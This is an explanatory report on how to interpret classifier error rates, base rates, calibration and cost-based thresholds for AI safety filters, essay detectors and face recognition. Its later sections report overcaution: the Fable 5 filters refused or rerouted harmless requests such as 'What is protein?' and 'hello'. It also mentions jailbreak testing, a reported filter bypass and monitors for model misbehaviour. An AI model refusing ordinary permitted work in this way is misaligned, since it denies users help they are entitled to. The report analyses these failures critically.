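For harmful content, the usual stand-in for the truth is human judgement. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label 1,050 exchanges with language models according to whether the response complied with a malicious intent. The annotators agreed on 92.6% of them. Together with each annotator's total, that figure determines the whole table:

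| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First annotator: harmless | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Most of the agreement is on harmless responses. Of the 171 responses that at least one annotator called harmful, both did so for only 93. Cohen's kappa is an agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Two people labeling at random, at the same rates as these annotators, would agree on 77.9% of cases. The annotators' actual agreement was 14.7 percentage points higher, out of a possible 22.1, which gives a kappa of 0.66.

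Suppose a classifier gives exactly the first annotator's labels. Scored against the second annotator's labels, it has 68 false positives among 947 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 7.2%. A classifier that copies the second annotator and is scored against the first has a false positive rate of only 1.1%, but its detection rate is 58%. Either classifier would get a perfect score if the tester had hired only the annotator it copies.

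Even a few wrong labels can make a low false positive rate look much higher than it is. Suppose that a share e of the cases labelled harmless are really harmful, and that the classifier flags those at its usual detection rate t. If its true false positive rate is f, the measured rate is (1 − e)f + et. When f is 0.5%, t is 90% and e is 1%, the measured rate is 1.4%, almost three times the true one. With the same labels, a classifier that made no errors would have a measured false positive rate of 1%.

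Wrong labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. The hypothetical filter at the start of this report wrongly flagged 19 of 950 harmless messages, or 2%. If an annotator had wrongly labeled 10 of those 19 harmful, perhaps misled by the same alarming word as the filter, the test would show 9 false positives among 940 messages labeled harmless, or just under 1%. The other 10 would count as correct detections.

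High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), two security practitioners decided which instructions to a coding agent were security rules, and they agreed on 90% of them (kappa 0.77). Yan takes such agreement as evidence that people can reproduce the labels by following the written guide, not as proof that the guide draws the line in the right place.

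Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Mishra and colleagues compared labels for whether a prompt was malicious with labels for whether the response was harmful, and the two matched on only 50.5% of 41,944 exchanges. Most of the mismatches were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious. Neither label establishes what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

### What disagreement proves

Some facts about errors can be established without labels. If two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on d cases, they have made at least d errors between them. If they are also both wrong on s of the cases where they agree, each of those cases adds two errors, so the total is d + 2s. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the same relation in terms of rates.

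Disagreements between classifiers can refute some accuracy claims. Suppose two vendors each promise an error rate of at most 1%, and a buyer runs both classifiers on the same 10,000 requests. The promises allow at most 200 errors in total. If the classifiers disagree on 300 requests, they have made at least 300 errors between them. At least one classifier has therefore made 150 or more errors, so its vendor's promise is false for this traffic, but the count doesn't show which classifier it is.

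The buyer only has to find the correct answers for the 300 disputed requests to learn which classifier is better. If the first classifier is right on 200 of them and the second on 100, the second has made 100 more errors overall, because shared mistakes add equally to both totals.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to alarms that work without an answer key. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel shows from the graders' totals alone that no answer key would make both of them more than 46% accurate on all three labels. But he stresses that the logic can't establish whether a correct answer key exists. If "harmful" has no sharp boundary, the 78 disagreements between Mishra's annotators may not all be mistakes.

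### Why agreement proves less

Counting how often classifiers disagree gives a minimum number of errors but no useful maximum, because classifiers can make the same mistakes. For example, two filters that pass every request always agree, and both miss every dangerous one. As Corrada-Emmanuel notes, checking for logical consistency can never reveal that classifiers are wrong when they agree.

Agreement between classifiers would be strong evidence that they are right if their mistakes were independent. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of cases, independently, would agree on 90.5% of cases and both be wrong on only 0.25%. If they made identical mistakes, they would agree on every case and both be wrong on 5%. For given error rates, two classifiers that agree more often also share more mistakes.

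Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On a yes-or-no question, two classifiers that are both wrong always give the same answer, so their outputs don't reveal the mistake.

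Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The same problem affects labels that come from a language model. Zhang and colleagues took three votes on every agent's run, all from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models under test. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. Estimating how many mistakes two classifiers share requires checking a random sample of the cases where they agree against evidence that doesn't depend on either classifier.

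## From error rates to the probability that this output is right

An AI-text detector with a 90% detection rate flags 90% of the essays that AI wrote. A teacher with a flagged essay instead needs to know the chance that AI wrote it. Bayes' rule gives that chance, but it requires the base rate as well as the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, and odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%.

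Suppose a share b of all cases are true yes cases. A classifier with detection rate d correctly labels a share b × d of all cases yes. If its false positive rate is f, it wrongly labels a share (1 − b) × f yes. The odds that a yes is right are therefore

(b × d) / ((1 − b) × f) = b / (1 − b) × d / f

On the right-hand side, b / (1 − b) is the odds that the claim is true before the output, and d / f is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a yes is if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the output. For a no, the likelihood ratio is (1 − d) / (1 − f), which is below 1 for any useful classifier.

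The invented message filter described earlier had a base rate of 5%, a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Its likelihood ratio is 45, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 19 into 45 to 19, a probability of 70%. This is the same as the precision in the table.

The likelihood ratio alone doesn't show how probable the claim is. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fever that doubles a patient's odds of flu. The doctor still has to know how common flu is. People often neglect this base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy, and according to the paper even experts make it. Some of the ten machine-learning practitioners interviewed for the paper struggled with the idea of a base rate.

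### A filter for rare harm

Suppose an AI company's safety filter checks 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of the harmful exchanges and, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 500 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flags are right, or 1.8%.

The filter's likelihood ratio is 1,800 (90% divided by 0.05%), so a flag is strong evidence. But the odds of harm were 1 to 99,999 before the flag, and multiplying them by 1,800 gives only about 1 to 56.

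The filter passes about 999,491 exchanges, one of which is harmful. A no lowers the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. Most of the reassurance comes from the base rate, since even a filter that passed everything would be correct on 99.999% of exchanges.

The harmful exchanges in this example are invented, but the 0.05% resembles a real figure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic. This is a flag rate, but the false positive rate can't be much higher if harmful exchanges are rare.

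Even without labels, the flag rate also puts an upper limit on precision. A filter can't correctly flag more exchanges than are harmful, so precision is at most the base rate divided by the flag rate. If 10 exchanges in a million are harmful and the new filter flags 500, at most 2% of its flags are right. For the previous version of Anthropic's filter, which flagged 0.38% of exchanges, the limit at that base rate would be 0.26%. If 250 exchanges in a million were harmful, at most half of the new filter's flags would be right.

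### One essay detector, two schools

Consider an essay detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so its likelihood ratio for a flag is 90. Two schools each run it on 10,000 essays. AI wrote a tenth of the essays at one school and a hundredth at the other.

| | A tenth AI-written | A hundredth AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human essays flagged | 90 | 99 |
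| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |
| Share of unflagged essays that are AI-written | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The detector has the same error rates at both schools, but a flag at the second school is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. More than half of its flags are right only where AI wrote more than about 1 in 91 essays.

Using a measured false positive rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite and every flag certain to be right, so the upper limit on the rate is safer to use. For the two detectors that made no false flags in Epoch AI's test, that limit was 0.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 165 for a detector that catches nearly all AI text. At the second school, a flag would then be about 63% likely to be right.

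Some classifiers provide much weaker evidence. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models at finding made-up references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are made up, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are right, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected fewer made-up references, but 9.3% of its flags are right at the same 2% rate because it flagged far fewer genuine references. Two DeepSeek models each detected at least 89% of made-up references, but fewer than 3% of their flags are right, which implies that they flagged more than half of the genuine references.

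### How accuracy hides false alarms

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, also depends on the base rate. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a small, fast safety classifier for AI agents on 79,987 labelled cases, and it was right on 91.78% of them. On the part of the test about harmful text and images, it was right on 85.20%, missing 1.76% of the unsafe cases but flagging 54.31% of the safe ones.

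These error rates produce an accuracy of 85% only if about three quarters of the cases were unsafe. A program that flagged every case as unsafe would have scored about 75%. With so few safe cases, the false alarms had little effect on overall accuracy, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

A flag on this material has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If 1% of the cases were unsafe, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right, and the accuracy would fall to 46%. The classifier's no is much better evidence, because it divides the odds of harm by about 26. The pattern was reversed on the cybersecurity cases, where the classifier flagged only 3.19% of the safe cases but missed 21.17% of the unsafe ones.

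The paper's headline accuracy of 93.72% comes from a different selection of 7,033 cases, and it doesn't show how many safe cases the classifier flagged either.

### When a score is a probability

The 48% at the second school is an average over all flagged essays, including some that barely reached the threshold and some that scored far above it. A teacher who can see the score might get a better estimate for a particular essay, if the score can be read as a probability.

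That requires calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p are true yes cases. To test this, researchers run the classifier on labelled cases and group the cases by confidence, meaning the probability that the classifier gives to its own label. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of labels that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

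ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 600 cases with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It labels another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine safety filters and found them badly overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' responses, and several filters gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%.

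Later filters do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 8.75 points for its own filter, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was still the best of the filters compared at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones.

Developers can often fix overconfidence by dividing the logarithm of the odds by one number, the temperature, which they choose to best fit labelled cases. A temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 99% to about 91% without changing how the cases rank. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), this adjustment cut a filter's calibration error from 4.3 to 1.5 points. It would do little for the rival filter in the same paper, which gave 99.8% of its cases a score of practically zero or one.

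A classifier with a small calibration error can still fail to separate positive cases from negative ones. If a detector gave every essay at the first school a 10% chance of being AI-written, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell which essays were AI-written.

Calibration may also fail to carry over from one set of cases to another. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a security filter's decision was right, then tested them on unfamiliar datasets. Estimates from the best combination of model and filter were still off by about 20 points on average, although the models still ranked the decisions well.

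A change in the base rate alone can cause this. Lek and colleagues convert their filter's score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and they trained it on equal numbers of each. Under that assumption, a probability of 99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In traffic where 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives only about a 0.1% probability of harm. Correcting for the base rate in this way works if harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in both settings and only their proportions differ.

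Many scores are not probabilities. A face recognition program turns each photo into a list of measurements and compares two lists. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the similarity score as a single number measuring how alike two faces are. Some systems show it as a percentage, such as the "93% match" in a Florida arrest that is now the subject of a lawsuit. But the chance that two photos show the same person also depends on how many other people could be the person in the first photo, which the score doesn't take into account.

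### Searching a large database

Every additional check adds another chance of a false positive. If a student submits 20 honest essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the police use it to compare a suspect's photo with 10 million faces. They should expect ten false matches. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US standards agency NIST, gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of faces. In this example, that chance is above 99.99%.

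Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person matched this way is the culprit. If the culprit is certainly in the database and the police have no other evidence, the odds that any one person in it is the culprit are about 1 to 10 million. Even if the program never misses a true match, so that a match has a likelihood ratio of a million, a match raises the odds to only 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the chance that the culprit is in the database is only 50%, the probability is about 5%.

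Face recognition programs that return the closest faces, whatever their scores, will return candidates even when the culprit is not in the database. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in the Florida case, points out that every candidate is then wrong, and that a large database is likely to contain a lookalike. A high similarity score may therefore partly reflect the size of the database.

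NIST warns that false match rates differ by age, sex and country of birth, so most false matches may come from one group. Suppose 2 million of the 10 million faces belong to the suspect's demographic group, where the false match rate is 4 in a million, and the rate for the other 8 million is 1 in 4 million. The overall rate is still one in a million, but eight of the ten expected false matches come from the suspect's group.

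The multiplication doesn't apply to every program. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms don't treat a search as N separate comparisons, and some keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows. The police would need test results for searches run with their particular program.

### Which base rate applies

Suppose AI wrote a tenth of the essays at a university but only a hundredth of those in its creative writing course. The 90%/1% detector flags an essay by a student on the course. The flag is 91% likely to be right if we use the university's base rate and 48% if we use the course's. The student also belongs to other groups, such as second-years and people who submitted at 3 a.m., and each may have its own rate. Deciding which group's rate to use is called the reference class problem.

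A narrower group usually reflects more of what the teacher knows about the student, which is a reason to prefer the course's rate. But narrower groups also contain fewer past cases, and the narrowest contains only this essay, so it has no useful base rate. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how narrow the group should be.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the choice of group. In Epoch's test, Originality.ai's false positive rate was about 10% on fiction and 1% on everything else. If the university's detector also had a 10% false positive rate on fiction, its likelihood ratio for a short story would be 9 instead of 90. Even at a base rate of a tenth, a flag on a story would be right only half the time.

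Researchers sometimes have to borrow a base rate from a different population. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure is a rate of malicious requests by users, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that it is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if its precision is at least 70% and it misses at most 25% of the bad cases. If the true base rate were 0.8%, a monitor with 70% precision at the 8% base rate would have a precision of about 18%.

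The base rate also depends on whether one counts papers or references. *HALLMARK* cites a search that found made-up references in 53 of 4,841 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, or 1.1%. A paper has many references, so the share of references that are made up should be well below the share of papers affected. Unless the search overlooked many cases, the 2% used earlier is too high for that conference. If 0.1% of references were made up, about 1 in 500 of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

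A school can estimate its own base rate from the share of essays its detector flags:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the 90%/1% detector flags 9.9% of essays, the estimated base rate is (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 10%. The method becomes unreliable when AI use is rare. At a flag rate of 1.89%, the estimated base rate is 1%, but it drops to 0.44% if the detector's false positive rate is really 1.5%. A teacher who is unsure of the base rate can calculate the probability that a flag is right using the lowest and highest plausible base rates, and see whether the difference matters.

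### When two detectors agree

A teacher might run a flagged essay through a second detector that also has a likelihood ratio of 90. If it flags the essay too, the two ratios can be multiplied only if the detectors err independently. The combined ratio would then be 8,100, and at a base rate of 1%, the double flag would be about 99% likely to be right.

That multiplication is valid if the detectors' errors are independent given the truth. Among human-written essays, the second detector must be no more likely to flag an essay that the first flagged than one it didn't, and the same must hold among AI-written essays. Across all essays, the two outputs will be correlated because both detectors respond to AI text.

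Without independence, the second likelihood ratio has to take account of the first flag, as the general formula in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues shows. The teacher needs to know how often the second detector flags essays that the first has already flagged, separately for AI-written and human essays. Suppose it flags 90% of the AI-written ones. The table shows how the value of a double flag depends on the human ones, at a base rate of 1%:

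| Share of the first detector's false flags that the second repeats | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that a double flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 8,100 | 99% |
| 10% | 810 | 89% |
| 50% | 162 | 62% |
| 90% | 90 | 48% |

In the last row, the second flag adds no evidence to the first, even though each detector alone has a false positive rate of 1%.

Real detectors can share many errors. In the Stanford study described earlier, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have flagged about three at most.

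To find out how much a second detector adds, a tester has to run both detectors on the same human-written essays and count the essays that both flag. If each detector has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both would flag only 1 human essay in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent human essays, with none flagged by both detectors.

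## Deciding when to act and when to give no answer

At the school where AI wrote 1% of the essays, a flag was 48% likely to be right. That may be enough to justify rereading the essay, but it is far from enough to justify expelling the student. Whether a probability is high enough to justify an action depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given the output and anything else the decision-maker knows. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong yes, which means acting when the claim is false. Let C_FN be the cost of a wrong no, which means not acting when the claim is true. Right decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

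(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The cutoff depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. Suppose that missing a dangerous request is 10,000 times as bad as sending a harmless one to a weaker model. The cutoff is then 1 / 10,001, so a 0.01% probability that a request is dangerous is enough to reroute it. If falsely accusing a student is 20 times as bad as missing a cheat, the cutoff is 20 / 21, or about 95%.

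With these costs, the last section's filter for rare harm should reroute every request it flags, even though only 1.8% of its flags are right. Neither school should accuse a student based on a flag alone. Even at the school where AI wrote a tenth of the essays, a flag was only 91% likely to be right.

The rule also works in reverse. At that school 900 flags were right and 90 were wrong, odds of 10 to 1. If the school punishes every flagged student, it is treating a false accusation as at most 10 times as bad as a missed case. At the other school 90 flags were right and 99 were wrong, so if it punishes every flagged student, it is treating a false accusation as less serious than a missed case. Few schools publish how much worse they consider a false accusation than a missed case, but anyone who knows how often a school's flags are right can work out what its practice implies.

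Combined with Bayes' rule, the costs determine how strong the evidence has to be. If b is the base rate, the likelihood ratio must exceed

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b

When 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless reroute, a likelihood ratio just above 10 is enough to justify rerouting. A filter that did little more than recognise the topic might reach that ratio. At a school with a base rate of 1%, an accusation needs a ratio above 1,980, but the essay detector's ratio was 90.

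Precision is an average over all flags, but the rule applies to each case. Suppose 800 of the first school's 990 flags have high scores, and 780 of those (97.5%) are right. The other 190 have scores near the threshold, and 120 of those (63%) are right. A school that knows only the 91% average shouldn't accuse anyone, but if it can see the scores, it could act on the 800 high-scoring flags and not on the other 190.

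### Capping one kind of error

Sometimes nobody has the numbers required to apply the cost rule. No AI company knows, for example, what share of its traffic comes from people who want to build a weapon. Very low cutoffs are also hard to check. If 10,000 requests each have a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, a tester should expect only one to be dangerous, and would need tens of thousands of labelled requests to learn whether the probabilities are even roughly right.

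The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out an alternative in 1933. The decision-maker caps the false positive rate and picks the classifier with the highest detection rate within that cap. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best classifier flags cases in descending order of likelihood ratio until it reaches the cap. The cost rule also flags every case above some likelihood ratio, so the two methods differ only in where they put the cutoff. A change in the base rate moves the cutoff under the cost rule but not under a cap.

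A low false positive rate alone can be a weak basis for acting on a flag. At a school where nobody uses AI, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags about 100 of 10,000 essays, all of them wrongly. If the school knew its base rate was zero, a rule that minimizes expected cost would have it ignore every flag.

The cost rule suits decisions like spam filtering, where past cases give a decent estimate of the probability and the same person loses the real email and reads the junk. A cap on an error rate is better when the base rate is unknown, or when an institution wants to promise every innocent person a limit on their risk of being flagged. A university could promise to flag at most 1 honest student in 1,000, however many others cheat. A hospital that screens for a deadly disease may instead cap the share of cases it misses and then keep false alarms as low as it can.

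Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used caps to set the thresholds of an Anthropic filter for questions about chemical weapons. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer as the model produced it. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying under three limits:

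- The filter could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- On WildChat's longer conversations, it could add at most half a percentage point to the model's own wrong refusals.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it could add at most 5 points.

They then ran the finished filter on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The filter may have flagged more than 19 conversations, because flagging one that Claude would have refused anyway doesn't raise the refusal rate. The model with the filter refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in the filter's training data, compared with 14%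 for the model without it.

The paper's best-known result came from a different filter, an early prototype. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A filter can usually catch more attacks by refusing more harmless requests, so a robustness result and a refusal rate are only informative together if they come from the same filter at the same thresholds.

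### Passing a case on

When the evidence is too weak to justify a yes or no, a classifier can also abstain, a third output that refers the case for further review. A teacher might then interview the student, or a slower but better classifier might decide.

Suppose that passing a case on costs d and always leads to the right answer. It is the cheapest option when d is less than the expected cost of acting and also less than the expected cost of not acting, which is true when

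d / C_FN < p < 1 − d / C_FP

Take a false accusation that costs 20, a missed case that costs 1 and an investigation that costs 0.5. Investigating is cheapest when p is between 0.5 and 0.975. These are the expected costs for a few essays:

| Chance that AI wrote the essay | Accuse | Do nothing | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 48% | 10.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 91% | 1.8 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
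| 96% | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

An average flag at the first school (91%) now leads to an investigation, while one at the second school (48%) falls just short of justifying one. If the school could only accuse the student or do nothing, the decision rule would favour an accusation over the 96% essay, which is above the threshold of about 95%. The option to investigate raises the threshold for an immediate accusation to 97.5%, so investigating becomes the better choice.

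This works only if d, the loss from an investigation, is fairly small. With these losses, the band disappears once d exceeds about 0.95, because either accusing or doing nothing then always has a lower expected loss than investigating. The value of d should include what an innocent student goes through during the inquiry, as well as the teacher's time.

Real investigations also make mistakes. If this one wrongly convicts 2% of the innocent students it looks into, each innocent student adds 0.4 to the expected loss (2% of 20). The bottom of the band then rises from 50% to about 64%, while the top barely moves. A careless inquiry therefore does most of its harm among students who were not strongly suspected. If the teacher simply trusts the flag during the inquiry, the inquiry adds to the loss without correcting any mistakes.

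### Two classifiers in a row

Anthropic's January 2026 filter for weapons questions, designed by Cunningham and colleagues, uses this idea to save computing power. A linear probe uses the protected model's activations to score every exchange, which takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. If the probe's score is low, the exchange goes through. If it is high, a second classifier, itself a language model, also scores the exchange. The filter then decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

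During a month of real traffic, the probe cleared most exchanges and sent about 5.5% to a second stage, which cleared all but 0.05% of total traffic. If the filter had refused every exchange the probe sent on, there would have been 110 times as many refusals.

A false positive at the first stage only uses some extra computing, but a harmful exchange missed there never reaches the second stage. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the whole filter catches about 93%. In an earlier version of the design, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their own tests. They limited false positives with the second threshold, which they set so that its classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

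The second score is also more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a language-model classifier than the scores of two such classifiers correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

Anthropic says the new filter adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filter. The refusal rate also fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the reduction in needless refusals because the two filters had different rules and thresholds. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older two-classifier design with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Two of their intermediate designs refused 0.036% and 0.038%, less than the final design's 0.05%.

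The 0.05% flag rate was measured on unlabeled traffic, so it limits wrong refusals to at most 1 exchange in 2,000 but doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong or how many cases the filter missed. A filter that refused 1 exchange in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate and catch almost nothing.

The 0.05% flag rate is also an average over all the model's users. If 1% of exchanges were about advanced biology or chemistry and all the flags fell on those, the flag rate in those fields would be 5%. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false positives rose more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

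### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic accepted far more false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after concluding that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. The new ones covered most requests about biology and chemistry, and much of cybersecurity.

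Like the biology filter, the cybersecurity filter blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Under the cost rule, a large margin is justified when a miss would be catastrophic, although Anthropic hasn't published a cost ratio.

The decision to act also depends on how much harm a false positive does. Anthropic reduced that harm by having an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the flagged requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a test in which the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. So the filter stopped at least 37% of the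 questions, and the weaker model answered those correctly.

A needless reroute does little harm when the user is asking exam questions. It does more harm in research that needs Fable 5's additional ability, which is also where the filter fires most. The harm can last beyond one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The original request can then trigger the filter again because it is still part of the conversation.

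At launch, Anthropic said the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average was almost useless to biologists and security researchers. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of Vals AI's questions in those two fields.

Users complained at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* describes a screenshot in which Fable 5 declined the request "Tell me about mitochondria." Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, couldn't get an answer even to "hello" and suspected that earlier chats about biology had caused this, which is plausible because the filter also reads the model's memory of past conversations. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable rejected even "innocuous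 tasks like reading a blog post". Users could see these reroutes, but a separate restriction on AI development initially weakened answers without notice (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic replied that it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" at first, and that it was working to reduce obstructions and give professional biologists access. It later added that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Releasing the model sooner let people in every other field use it in the meantime.

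Screenshots can't establish how common such flags were, because people post the most absurd ones. But some of those flags are hard to defend individually, even if a miss would be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can also explain protein, so the switch withheld nothing. C_FN should count only the harm that acting would prevent, which here is zero, so no probability would justify the reroute.

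Anthropic's reply works better as a defence of the whole filter. If it couldn't yet build a classifier that let the protein question through and still stopped dangerous ones, it had to choose between a crude filter and a later launch. The cost rule applies to that choice too, but there it means weighing a delay for all users against needless reroutes for some.

### Narrowing the filter

For the August 2026 revision, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and described the harmless uses in detail. The revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and biology requests that still trigger the classifier now go to the newer Opus 5.

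Anthropic has described the 85% fall in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by that much. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, gives the same figure for flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be accurate only if the filter's flags on professional research fell by a similar proportion or made up a small part of the total.

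On either reading, the number measures a change in how often the filter fires and doesn't measure misses. Suppose the old filter rerouted 100,000 requests and the new one would reroute only 15,000 of them. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless reroute, the change is an improvement as long as at most eight of the other 85,000 requests were dangerous. To support that claim by sampling, Anthropic would have to check about 30,000 of the newly allowed requests and find nothing dangerous. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no miss rate.

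Anthropic first made the cybersecurity filter stricter after Amazon researchers reported a way around it. The US government responded to the report on June 12 with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model until July 1. Anthropic retrained the classifier to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and accepted more false positives on routine coding and debugging.

In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to the Amazon report. If those results are right, the miss did the public little harm, but it left Anthropic without its best public model for nearly three weeks. The company that sets the threshold may therefore have stronger reasons to avoid misses than the public does, while false positives mostly harm its users. Anyone who uses a cost ratio to set a threshold therefore needs to state whose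 losses it includes.

Anthropic also loosened this filter with Fable 5.1, and users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

### People who try to evade the filter

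An error rate is an average over a set of cases. It can be a fair guide to how a filter will perform on honest users, because they don't choose their words to get past it. It is less reliable for people trying to evade the filter, who can keep changing their wording until something works.

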